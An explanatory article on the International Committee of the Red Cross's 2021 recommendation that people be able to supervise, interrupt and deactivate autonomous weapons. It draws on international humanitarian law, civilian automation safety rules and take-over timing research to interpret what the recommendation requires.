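# The Red Cross's 2021 recommendation that humans be able to supervise, interrupt and deactivate autonomous weapons

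## Autonomous weapons, the law of armed conflict and the role of the Red Cross

An autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention after a person activates it. Armed forces have used a few kinds for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles and rockets. On 12 May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that initiated the Geneva Conventions, recommended that states adopt binding rules to ban some kinds of autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The last restriction it listed was that people should be able to supervise a weapon while it operates, intervene in time and deactivate it. The recommendation is not law, because the ICRC can propose rules but only states can make treaties.

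### From activation to strike

After a person launches an autonomous weapon or switches it on, its sensors measure the surroundings. Depending on the weapon, they may register heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a legal paper first published in October 2025. The weapon compares these readings with a target profile, a generalized description of the kind of thing it should hit, such as the radar signature of a type of warship or the shape and infrared signature of a type of armoured vehicle. It strikes when the readings match the profile.

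The profile is only a proxy for a target, as the ICRC (2021) explained in the background paper to its recommendation. Someone who fires a rifle picks out a particular person or object, whereas someone who activates an autonomous weapon chooses a description, an area and a period of time, and anything that fits the description within those bounds triggers a strike. *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Neil Davison's explainer for the ICRC, says that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where, and may be unable to tell in advance whether the matching shape will be a military vehicle or a civilian car, or who will be next to it.

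Autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because they are set off by a person or vehicle. Machine learning adds a further difficulty, because users may be unable to predict what the software will identify as a target.

A ship's close-in defence gun is a simple example. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that can search for, evaluate, track and engage targets by itself. The fact sheet on the gun, the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), gives a rate of fire of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, which comes to about twenty seconds of shooting. Its target profile consists almost entirely of motion. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute,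 lists the checks that the control system runs on an object its radar has found:

- Is the object getting closer?
- Will it hit the ship if it keeps to its predicted path?
- Is its speed between a set minimum and maximum?

The crew can adjust the speed limits by hand. If several objects qualify at once, close-in guns generally engage the most imminent threat first. The checks do not establish what an object is or whether anyone is aboard. Most of these guns lack the radio interrogation equipment that larger air defence systems use to recognise friendly aircraft.

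Air defence systems can usually run in two modes. In one, an operator must approve every launch or burst of fire. In the other, the system fires by itself when an object meets its criteria, while an operator watches and can abort. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally run in the second mode, because they are a ship's last line of defence. Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that on 30 January 2024 the destroyer used its Phalanx gun against a missile fired from Yemen that had come within a nautical mile. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers that distance in about six seconds, which leaves an operator little time to act.

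By definition, an autonomous weapon can strike without a person's involvement. A Phalanx gun in its automatic mode can do this, so it is autonomous even while an operator watches it with a hand near the switch. The ICRC's requirement for human supervision makes sense only if a weapon can be both autonomous and supervised.

The Phalanx is also an easy case because its user faces little uncertainty. A captain who activates the gun on the open sea does not know which missile it will hit or exactly when, but knows that the target will be fast, close and heading for the ship. The user of a weapon that spends hours searching a wide area for vehicles knows far less. The ICRC says this uncertainty grows with longer operations, larger areas, more strikes, and surroundings that are crowded or change quickly.

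### Remotely controlled drones and advisory software

Most armed drones are not autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones points out that their operators, who may be far from the battlefield, identify the targets and decide when to fire. An autopilot does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, and neither does a guidance system that keeps a missile locked on to its target, because a person still chooses the specific target.

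Remotely controlled and autonomous weapons may have identical hardware. Many remotely controlled weapons can already find and track targets, and the ICRC warned in 2021 that a software upgrade, or merely a change of doctrine, would let them fire on their own. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, changed in the opposite direction. Its maker designed it to carry out every step from detection to firing by itself. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must type a password before the gun can shoot. SIPRI reported in 2017 that, according to the maker, every customer had set the gun to that mode.

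Software that only advises people falls outside the definition too. Armies use such decision support systems to sift intelligence, rank possible targets or alert an operator that a wanted person has arrived at a certain place. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes autonomous weapons, which execute targeting decisions, from advisory software, which helps a human make them. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by advisory software does harm only if a person acts on it.

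Requiring an operator's approval is less of a safeguard than it sounds, because people tend to trust automated outputs over their own judgement (automation bias). An operator who approves every recommendation adds little. Blanchard and Bruun also doubt that the two categories can always be separated. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself, so a crew can move it into or out of the category of autonomous weapons by changing a setting.

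### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, consists of customary rules and treaties, above all the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. It applies to every weapon, old or new. Three of its rules govern attacks.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who have surrendered or been left defenceless by wounds are also protected from attack.

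*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

The rule of *precautions* requires an attacker to do everything feasible to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. This includes checking the target, choosing the weapon, giving warning where circumstances permit, and stopping an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

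These rules bind people, so a commander cannot leave compliance to a machine. Each rule requires a judgement about a particular target in particular circumstances, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know the specific target or circumstances in advance. In the ICRC's view, the user must therefore judge beforehand every strike the weapon might carry out, over the whole area and period in which it is active.

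How hard it is for an autonomous weapon to identify a lawful target depends on the target. A warship or a military radar is a military objective by nature, and it will very probably still be one when the weapon finds it. A utility truck is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it, and fleeing civilians may be driving the same model down the same road. People are harder still, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like a soldier about to raise one to fire.

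Lawyers also disagree about whether an "attack" with such a weapon begins when the weapon is activated or only when something triggers a strike. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because no person need make a decision after that. On that view, the user makes the legal judgement before the strike, perhaps long before, and supervision matters because the facts may change in the meantime.

States disagree about how much of this existing law already settles. The ICRC says existing law imposes strict limits but leaves questions open, and it wants new rules to settle them. Some governments reply that existing law and national measures are enough.

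### What the ICRC is

The ICRC was founded in 1863 and is based in Geneva. In the mission statement attached to its recommendation, the ICRC (2021) describes itself as an impartial, neutral and independent organization whose task is to protect and assist victims of armed conflict. It initiated the Geneva Conventions, and states gave it formal tasks under them, such as visiting prisoners of war. It has also long helped prepare new humanitarian law, including bans and restrictions on particular weapons.

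That history and its caution give the ICRC a hearing that campaign groups do not automatically get. Davison writes that the organisation, as guardian of this body of law, does not recommend new rules lightly, and its record on autonomous weapons is consistent with this. It first voiced concern publicly in 2011. An earlier ICRC leaflet, *Autonomous weapon systems Q and A*, stated that the organisation had not joined the calls for a ban or a moratorium. From 2015 it urged states to agree on limits, but left open whether these should be treaty rules, policy standards or shared practices. It did not recommend binding law until May 2021. Experts told Tucker (2021), in *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, that the move would reshape the international discussion. That forecast, made within a day of the announcement, was about the ICRC's influence, and states are not obliged to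 follow its recommendations.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its expert group

The main forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty concluded in 1980 and in force since 1983. The convention is a framework, and the rules are in protocols attached to it. Each protocol covers a type of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. A further protocol could cover autonomous weapons.

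The member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal by formally objecting, or bargain for a weaker text. The advantage of consensus is that any text they adopt has at least the acquiescence of the major military powers taking part.

In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their protocol on landmines, but a large majority of states thought the result too weak. In 1997 those states agreed on a separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines altogether, which the United States, Russia and China did not join. For autonomous weapons, Davison leaves open either a new CCW protocol or another binding instrument.

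CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and in 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts to do so formally. The group is a negotiating body of government delegations. The ICRC and campaign groups may speak in it but do not take part in decisions. It reports to the member states, which decide what it works on next. In 2019 the member states adopted eleven guiding principles, confirmed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and agreed to seek consensus recommendations on "aspects of the normative and operational framework", which does not commit them to a treaty. The United Nations General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, also passed resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024, but these do not bind states as a treaty would.

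### The recommendation of May 2021

The ICRC asked states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also asked them to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people.

For all remaining autonomous weapons it proposed a combination of four kinds of restriction:

1. limits on the types of target, for example to military objectives by nature;
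2. limits on how long, over how large an area and on what scale the weapon operates;
3. limits on the situations of use, for example to places where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
4. requirements for the interaction between human and machine, notably effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation.

A Phalanx defending a warship far from shipping lanes would already come close to meeting all four of the ICRC's restrictions. The ICRC based them largely on what armed forces were doing in 2021. By its account, a human operator supervised almost all autonomous weapons in real time and could step in, but the ICRC feared that this practice would not last.

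States would have to write the fourth restriction, or any other part of the list, into a treaty to make it law, and the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Governments have argued since 2021 over whether to make such a treaty and how to word it, most recently at a United Nations weapons conference that reached its decision on 21 November 2026.

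## Lessons from civilian automation, 2015 to 2019

The ICRC took about four years to arrive at its requirement on supervision and deactivation. In 2015 it began asking states for limits on autonomy in weapons, but did not specify what an operator must be able to do. It then asked roboticists and computer scientists how people keep control of autonomous machines in civilian life, and much of the resulting report concerns how that control fails. In August 2019 it told the CCW's expert group that human supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate a weapon were "absolute minimum requirements".

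### From limits to minimum requirements

In *Autonomous weapon systems*, a statement to a CCW meeting in April 2015, the ICRC asked states to agree on what makes human control of a weapon meaningful. It asked them to discuss which types of control are necessary, in which situations, and at which stage between programming and the strike. The ICRC observed that a human operator oversaw most existing autonomous weapons in real time, but it did not ask states to require this.

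A year later, in a paper for the next CCW meeting, the ICRC (2016) listed eight characteristics that may decide whether armed forces can use an autonomous weapon lawfully. Seven were the weapon's task, type of target, surroundings, movement and reliability, how long it operates, and how far it adapts its own behaviour. The last on the list was the potential for a person to supervise the weapon and deactivate it. The ICRC regarded this as a way to reduce risk when a weapon's effects are hard to predict, but the paper did not treat it as essential.

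The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) then urged states to work urgently on limits. That November, a working paper, *The Element of Human Control*, listed supervision, intervention and deactivation among the key aspects of control, alongside predictability, reliability and constraints on where and how a weapon operates. The ICRC referred delegates back to it in March 2019. In June 2019, the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* still asked states what level of supervision, intervention and ability to deactivate they should require. The ICRC posed this as a question because it wanted governments to work out the answer, not because it was undecided.

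The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a three-page working paper of 20 August 2019 for the expert group (WP.7), starts from the user's uncertainty about what an autonomous weapon will hit, when and where. To counter that risk, the ICRC wrote, supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate the weapon are absolute minimum requirements. It added that the weapon's design must allow for meaningful and timely intervention, and that even this is "no panacea".

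This standard is a minimum, so a weapon that nobody can supervise or stop is unacceptable, and one with an operator and a switch may be unacceptable too. As in 2015, the ICRC doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law except in very narrow scenarios and simple environments. WP.7 was the executive summary of a longer report of the same title, which gives the reasons.

### Factory robots, autopilots and self-driving cars

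The ICRC's August 2019 report drew on a meeting in Geneva on 7 and 8 June 2018. The ICRC invited fourteen outside experts, mostly academic roboticists and computer scientists, together with a few people from diplomacy, the United Nations and the AI company DeepMind. Davison, who later wrote the ICRC's explainer, combined their discussions with further research. The conclusions are the ICRC's and not necessarily the participants'. The report draws analogies from civilian safety rules and existing research, and includes no new experiments.

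Industrial robots have the clearest rules. An American industry standard requires a manual emergency stop that overrides every other control, cuts power to moving parts and stays active until someone resets it. Barriers or cages keep workers away from the robot, which must stop automatically if someone enters the enclosed area while it is in autonomous mode. Robots that share a workspace with people must slow down when someone is near.

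Aircraft rules give each pilot a control for disengaging the autopilot quickly, and the crew pushing against the autopilot must not create an unsafe condition. European and American regulators also require that no single fault cause a catastrophic failure, and that such a failure be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the service life of all aircraft of that type.

Self-driving cars were still in testing in 2019. California's rules for tests with a driver required the driver to control the car or actively monitor it, ready to take over immediately. American federal policy recommended that the car alert its driver when it malfunctioned or needed help. Where there might be no driver, the car had to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, for example by pulling out of traffic and stopping.

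In all three cases, a person's ability to intervene is one of several protections. Factories also use cages, aircraft must meet reliability rules, and cars have an automatic fallback. The ICRC concluded that standards for human control of weapons should be at least as stringent as these civilian standards.

Civilian safety rules try to prevent harm altogether, but weapons are meant to destroy, so the ICRC describes the aim for them as minimal risk of indiscriminate or unintended effects. A battlefield also has no safety cage around it, and the enemy will try to deceive sensors and jam radios. These differences mostly strengthen the ICRC's argument, because if engineers do not rely on a human supervisor alone in a fenced factory, there is less reason to do so in a war. The analogy does not show how much supervision a particular weapon needs.

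### Over-trust and lost awareness

An operator may fail even with the three things the ICRC says are needed to intervene: continuous awareness of the situation, enough time, and a means of intervening, such as a permanent communication link or physical controls.

One reason is automation bias, which affects people who watch a machine as well as people who approve its recommendations. Another is what the ICRC calls the "moral buffer", where an operator comes to see the machine as a legitimate authority and shifts responsibility for the outcome onto it.

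Familiarity with a machine also changes when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new waypoint. They all watched the same recorded runs, so the researchers could compare their timing directly. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot longer to free itself. Only five participants counted as experienced. Waiting was reasonable in this study because the worst outcome was a stuck robot. With an autonomous weapon, the same habit would use up the time available to prevent a strike.

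*FleetScape*, a 2026 paper on controlling groups of drones, divides situational awareness into the usual three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A supervisor depends heavily on anticipation. The ICRC points out that an operator can judge when to intervene only by knowing how the machine will behave in the near future, and that requires fairly predictable surroundings. Supervision therefore works best in places where a weapon is least likely to need correcting.

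*Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers had to regain awareness quickly. It tested 118 people and analysed the results of 113. The car drove itself at 110 kilometres an hour behind another vehicle while the driver read a text on a side screen for about six minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary one eight seconds ahead. The car then signalled the driver to take over. Two faster cars were approaching from behind in the left-hand lane.

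Sixty-three drivers avoided a collision and fifty crashed. Most of those who crashed hit the first of the two overtaking cars, so they had presumably reacted to the obstacle in time but steered into traffic they had missed or misjudged. After the drive, the researchers asked everyone to mark the vehicles that had been around them and how fast each was moving relative to their own car. The drivers who had crashed scored lower on average.

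That difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the crash may have disturbed people's memories. The crash rate of 44 per cent does not apply to driving in general, because the researchers adapted a scenario that had already split drivers roughly in half. The pattern of the crashes is more informative than the rate, because it shows that a fast intervention by someone who does not know the surroundings can cause a different accident. An operator who diverts a munition from a bus may face the same problem.

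### When stopping is dangerous

Safety-critical civilian machines generally have an override, which the ICRC calls a "big red button". The button works well if the machine can stop without hurting anyone. A factory robot usually can, although the American standard requires that its arm not drop a dangerous load if it loses power.

Interrupting an automated system immediately can be more dangerous than waiting. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so somebody has to fly it when the autopilot disengages. The ICRC warns that this change to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot does not know the current situation. It cites Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disengaged and the crew let the aircraft stall. A car that brakes to a standstill on a busy motorway may also cause the collision that the stop was meant to prevent.

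Designers therefore add fail-safes, mechanisms that act when no person can intervene or when intervention would be unsafe. A fail-safe might deactivate a machine after a malfunction or in surroundings it was not built for. The designer must decide beforehand which state is safe, and that depends on the machine and where it is.

A rule that requires only an off switch doesn't settle how much of a weapon system an operator should be able to stop, or what happens afterwards. Holding fire is usually safe for civilians nearby, but it may be fatal for the crew of a ship under missile attack. If an operator switches off a Phalanx gun because one of the approaching objects could be a friendly aircraft, the ship also loses its defence against the others. The ICRC notes that a person may be able to intervene either in a specific function or in the machine's general goals, and an operator who can cancel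 a single engagement need not shut down the whole defence. Cutting the engine of a munition in flight is also risky, because it will still come down somewhere with its explosive on board.

### How long people take

Researchers have measured human reactions far more often for automated driving than for weapons, at least in published research. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants that measured the time between a request to take over, or a visible hazard, and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The 520 average times from these experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and people generally take longer when they have more time.

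Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments:

| Change in conditions | Effect on the average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Driver holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Second take-over compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Request to take over compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
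| Audible request compared with a visual one only | 1.41 seconds faster (few experiments) |

Practice, free hands and an audible alarm therefore matter more than the driver's age, which had no consistent effect. But the average of 2.72 seconds is not a safe allowance. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, and the averages left out drivers who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues state that their analysis cannot show how much time is safe, because accidents come from the slowest responses, not the average one.

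Drivers can touch the controls several seconds before they regain control of the car. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports a simulator experiment in which drivers pressed the take-over button after an average of 3.12 seconds. They then needed another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control, and in one case 21.20 seconds. Of the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise, one described less than seven seconds as insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another described ten seconds as adequate.

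A more recent review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), found that the time drivers need to take over control varies too much between people and situations for any fixed allowance to suit everyone. Many drivers need far longer than the average. Giving everybody a very long warning would not solve this, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm and ignore it.

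*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road-vehicle tests in which two cars drifted out of their lanes when they reached the limits of their software. On average, one car asked the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both drivers had a working steering wheel and the authority to use it, but anyone who relied on the warning would almost certainly have reacted too late.

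These figures do not transfer directly to weapons. Cancelling a strike may take one command, whereas a driver has to steer and brake through traffic. But the judgement is likely to be harder. A stationary car is plainly an obstacle, while a weapon's operator may have to decide whether a shape on a display is an army truck or a civilian one. The operator may also get no warning. A car's software can often detect that it has reached its limits and alert the driver. If a weapon's sensors match a bus to the profile of an armoured vehicle, the system is working as designed, so the operator has to notice the mistake without an alert.

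### The timing condition

The ICRC's demand for "enough time to intervene" can be written as a sum:

**time to notice + time to judge + time to transmit + time to take effect < time left before the strike**

The count begins when the first sign of a problem reaches the weapon's sensors or someone observing the area. *Noticing* includes any delay before that information reaches the operator. *Judging* means working out what is happening and deciding whether to stop the attack. *Transmitting* covers the time the command takes to reach the weapon, and *taking effect* covers whatever the weapon must do to comply, such as turning away or halting its firing sequence. A remote operator depends on the link in both directions, so *Improved Perceptual Quality of Traffic Signs and Lights for the Teleoperation*, a paper on remotely driven cars, counts both the delay in video reaching the driver and the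 delay in steering commands reaching the car.

In a hypothetical example, a civilian vehicle drives into the target area 12 seconds before a strike. The operator notices it after 4 seconds and needs 5 more to judge that the attack must stop. The command takes 1 second to arrive and 1 second to take effect, so the attack is stopped after 11 seconds, 1 second before the strike would have happened.

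Suppose the same operator supervises two weapons, and both raise an alarm at the same moment with 12 seconds left. The operator notices both after 4 seconds but can judge only one at a time. The first intervention still takes 11 seconds, but the second has to wait 5 seconds, so it takes 16 and comes 4 seconds too late. As the last column shows, a brief radio failure is enough to prevent a timely intervention even with one weapon.

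| Step (seconds) | One alarm | Second of two alarms | One alarm, link down for 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait while the operator judges the first alarm | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Judge | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait for the link to return | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Transmit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **11** | **16** | **14** |
| **Result with 12 seconds left** | Stops in time | 4 seconds late | 2 seconds late |

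The operator with two alarms could stop both weapons first and investigate afterwards. Stopping them would take only 6 seconds, because the operator would not spend time judging the alarms beforehand. This is a good policy when a halt does little harm, but not when the weapons are shooting down incoming missiles.

To estimate how many drones one person can control, researchers use the time a drone can work unaided and the time each interaction takes. They call the result "fan-out", as *FleetScape* explains. The estimate describes an ordinary workload, so it is little assurance that a person could cope if several drones needed attention in the same few seconds. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and drone operations, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds in a field study, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. Civil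 rules for small drones allow only one aircraft per person unless the operator has a waiver.

States or designers can also lengthen the time available to the operator. The ICRC suggested safeguards that always alert the operator and always leave enough time for a person to intervene or give authorization before an attack begins. A slow operator fails to prevent a wrongful strike if the weapon fires unless someone objects, but only loses the target if the weapon waits for approval, although a weapon in that mode is no longer autonomous. The report describes direct human control over targeting as the most effective answer to unpredictability, and supervision of an autonomous weapon as a weaker one. However, any built-in pause may get the crew killed when a missile is six seconds from their ship.

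### When the radio link fails

If the link fails and does not come back, the command to stop never reaches the weapon. The operator in the example could recognise the civilian vehicle instantly and still be unable to stop the strike. The failure may also cut off the pictures from the weapon, in which case the operator would not know that the strike needed to be stopped.

This is why the ICRC asks for a permanent communication link to remotely operating systems or for direct physical controls. The requirement conflicts with one of the main military reasons for building autonomous weapons. The ICRC noted in 2016 that armed forces want systems that can operate where communications are unavailable, and that contact is particularly difficult to maintain underwater. An American military research programme has tested groups of cooperating aircraft under a single mission commander, and *GURU* recounts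 that some of the trials took place with communications offline. While the link is down, the commander can rely only on instructions given earlier.

A designer can program the weapon to break off its attack when it loses contact. If the weapon in the example waited 2 seconds after losing contact and took 1 more second to break off, it would stop in 3 seconds without a human decision. But an enemy could then stop the attack at will by jamming the link. If the weapon instead continues without contact, jamming cuts off the human supervisor while the weapon keeps searching for targets. Armed forces can avoid this dilemma by keeping the weapon within reach of a physical switch, as on a ship, or by using it only where they can rely on the link. Either choice gives up some of the range and independence they wanted from an autonomous weapon.

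## The 2021 recommendation and what its words require

By the end of 2019, the ICRC considered human supervision of autonomous weapons essential, but too unreliable to be the only safeguard. It then worked with SIPRI on a joint project to determine which other safeguards a weapon needs. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts the options into three kinds of control. Eleven months later, the ICRC based its recommendation to states on these.

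### Three kinds of control

The project brought about thirty experts to a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. They worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and varied the target, the sensors, the communication link and the presence of civilians. No single set of safeguards suited every case, but most cases called for some of each kind:

- *Control over the weapon's parameters* limits what it may hit, how long and where it may operate, and what effects it may have. It includes a means of deactivation and fail-safes that act if the weapon malfunctions or leaves its permitted area.
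- *Control over the environment* keeps civilians away from the weapon. A commander can use it only in empty places, or clear an area with barriers, warnings or an exclusion zone.
- *Control through human–machine interaction* lets a person supervise the weapon, veto a strike, abort the mission or switch the weapon off.

Together these controls should give the user reasonable certainty about what the weapon will do in a particular place, but each can fail when used alone. A list of permitted targets is little help if a house was a lawful target an hour ago and the soldiers in it have since left. Armed forces put fences and warning signs around minefields, but Boulanin and colleagues note that these did not protect civilians well enough. A human supervisor may be inattentive or too slow.

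Some of the experts thought that a sufficiently sophisticated weapon would need less human control, while others thought the law requires human judgement however good the machine is. Both groups accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum, so the ICRC could build on them without settling that dispute.

### From three controls to four restrictions

The conclusions of the joint report were the authors' own, but the ICRC cited it in 2021 among the foundations of its new position. The elements reappear in that position as follows:

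| Safeguard discussed in 2020 | Place in the recommendation of May 2021 |
|---|---|
| Limits on the type of target | Restriction on targets, and a ban if the targets are people |
| Limits on duration, area and effects | Restriction on duration, area and scale |
| Keeping civilians out of the area | Restriction on situations of use |
| Supervision, intervention and deactivation by a person | Requirements for human–machine interaction |
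| Automatic fail-safes | Not on the list |
| Functioning that the user can understand and predict | Ban on unpredictable weapons |

Boulanin and colleagues had written that weapons that target people would probably always need either a supervisor who can override them or a person who controls each strike. The ICRC went further and proposed banning these weapons even when a supervisor can override them.

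The ICRC's position on weapons that target objects is less clear. In 2021 it asked states to regulate these weapons "including through a combination of" the four restrictions, but did not say that every weapon must meet all four. Boulanin and colleagues thought supervision might be unnecessary in a few narrow cases, if the other controls made the user sufficiently certain that nobody protected by the law was at risk. The ICRC made no such exception, and in 2019 it had described supervision and deactivation as absolute minimum requirements, which favours the strict reading that every such weapon must allow both.

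Campaigners paid more attention to the overall structure than to this ambiguity. In its response, *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, the London-based campaign group Article 36 welcomed the pairing of bans with restrictions as an emerging consensus. The group had already proposed a similar structure, so its approval is weak evidence of consensus. Its other example, an ethics committee of the French defence ministry, is better evidence. The committee had also judged some systems unacceptable and others in need of regulation, although it proposed different rules.

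### Why the ICRC asked for binding rules

Boulanin and colleagues had left open whether states should adopt rules, standards or best practices. In an interview for Byrne's *Limits on Autonomous Weapons* (2021), two months before the ICRC announced its position, Davison said that most states wanted binding rules while others preferred standards or best practices, but that their views on the substance were converging. He also called it "crunch time" for the CCW, which was due to hold its five-yearly review conference at the end of 2021.

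In May the ICRC said it favored binding rules because they would settle questions that existing law leaves open and offer certainty and stability. It feared that without them, new military practices would erode the protection people already have in war.

That fear is plausible because the practice of supervising these weapons conflicts with the reasons for building them. The ICRC listed four advantages that supporters of autonomous weapons expect:

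- faster attacks;
- control of an area without soldiers or constant monitoring;
- attacks that continue when communications fail;
- larger numbers of weapons for each person operating them.

A commander who must keep someone watching every weapon, with the time and means to stop it, gives up part of each advantage. The ICRC expected that, without agreed limits, future weapons might be "used without effective human supervision, timely intervention or deactivation". It used the same phrase in its requirement, but as an obligation.

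For this reason, a voluntary practice may not last. But the states that most want the advantages might not join a treaty that takes them away. The ICRC welcomed other measures alongside a treaty, including political declarations, technical standards for testing and national moratoria.

### The four key words

The ICRC asks states to regulate human–machine interaction, "notably to ensure effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". "Notably" leaves room for further requirements, such as operator training. The ICRC did not define the other terms in its position, so readers have to work out most of their meaning from the background paper and the ICRC's earlier work.

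The word *effective* rules out supervision in name only. An operator may trust a machine too much, but Boulanin and colleagues warn that people who have seen a system raise false alarms may also ignore it when it is right. They give the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 by the American warship USS *Vincennes* in 1988 as an example. They also recount that, after Patriot missile systems were involved in two friendly-fire incidents in 2003, an American commander asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

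Continuous training helps operators supervise effectively, as do tasks that keep them searching instead of passively watching. The display also matters, because an operator who sees video of a vehicle and the street around it can judge more than an operator who sees a moving symbol on a radar screen. By this standard, a state could not show that supervision is effective merely by showing that a person is at a console.

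*Timely* means that the ICRC's earlier timing condition must hold. Boulanin and colleagues write that the delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response may alone last from milliseconds to minutes. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina writes that designers may have to make autonomous systems run at human speed, because otherwise the systems make decisions too fast for anyone to intervene.

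The ICRC did not specify what an intervention must come in time to prevent. *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, the speech in which ICRC president Maurer presented the recommendation, describes a weapon that mistakes civilian buses for troop transports. It starts striking every bus over a wide area, and the user cannot stop it. A user who could switch it off after the first strike would save the passengers of the other buses but not those of the first. The background paper describes the aim as preventing violations of the law, which suggests that the user should be able to act before the first bus is hit.

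*Intervention* covers more than switching the weapon off, since the ICRC uses a separate word for deactivation. The ICRC observed that operators of existing weapons can authorise a strike, override the weapon, veto its choice or deactivate it. An off switch alone would give an operator only the last of these options. The recommendation does not make clear whether that is enough, but its use of both words suggests that an operator should be able to cancel one strike without deactivating the weapon.

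*Deactivation* ends the weapon's ability to select and strike targets. In his interview with Byrne, Davison said that a supervisor could do this remotely or a mechanism in the weapon could do it, and summed up the requirement as "somewhere to turn it off, essentially". Two months later the ICRC listed deactivation under human–machine interaction, which implies that a person does it. An automatic shut-off would therefore be a useful addition to a person's ability to deactivate the weapon, but probably not a substitute for it. The ICRC later mentioned automatic mechanisms explicitly, and by March 2026 it was asking for self-destruction or self-neutralization "where necessary".

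### Numbers, speed, people and links

The ICRC set no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise. Boulanin and colleagues reproduce a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robotic vehicles safely:

**people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1**

A payload is the equipment a vehicle carries, such as a weapon, and the extra person is a safety officer. One vehicle with one payload needs three people, and ten such vehicles need 21. By that calculation, a swarm would need more people than drones, which would remove one of the main reasons to use one. The ICRC did not adopt this formula or any other, so a state with one operator per gun and a state with one operator for fifty drones could both claim effective supervision.

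The ICRC also did not set a minimum time for intervention or say who must be able to intervene. That person might be the operator, the commander who ordered the attack or someone else in the chain of command. Several people can check one another's decisions, and Boulanin and colleagues doubt that one person can watch the weapon, its targets and the surroundings at once. But they also warn that dividing the work may weaken control if nobody is clearly responsible for stopping the attack.

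The text does not repeat the ICRC's 2019 call for a permanent communication link or physical controls. It also does not specify how reliable a link must be, or what the weapon should do when an enemy jams the link. This was already a practical question in 2021. Article 36 drew attention to a United Nations panel's report on fighting in Libya in March 2020, which described munitions programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator. The report does not make clear how often, if at all, the munitions struck targets in that mode.

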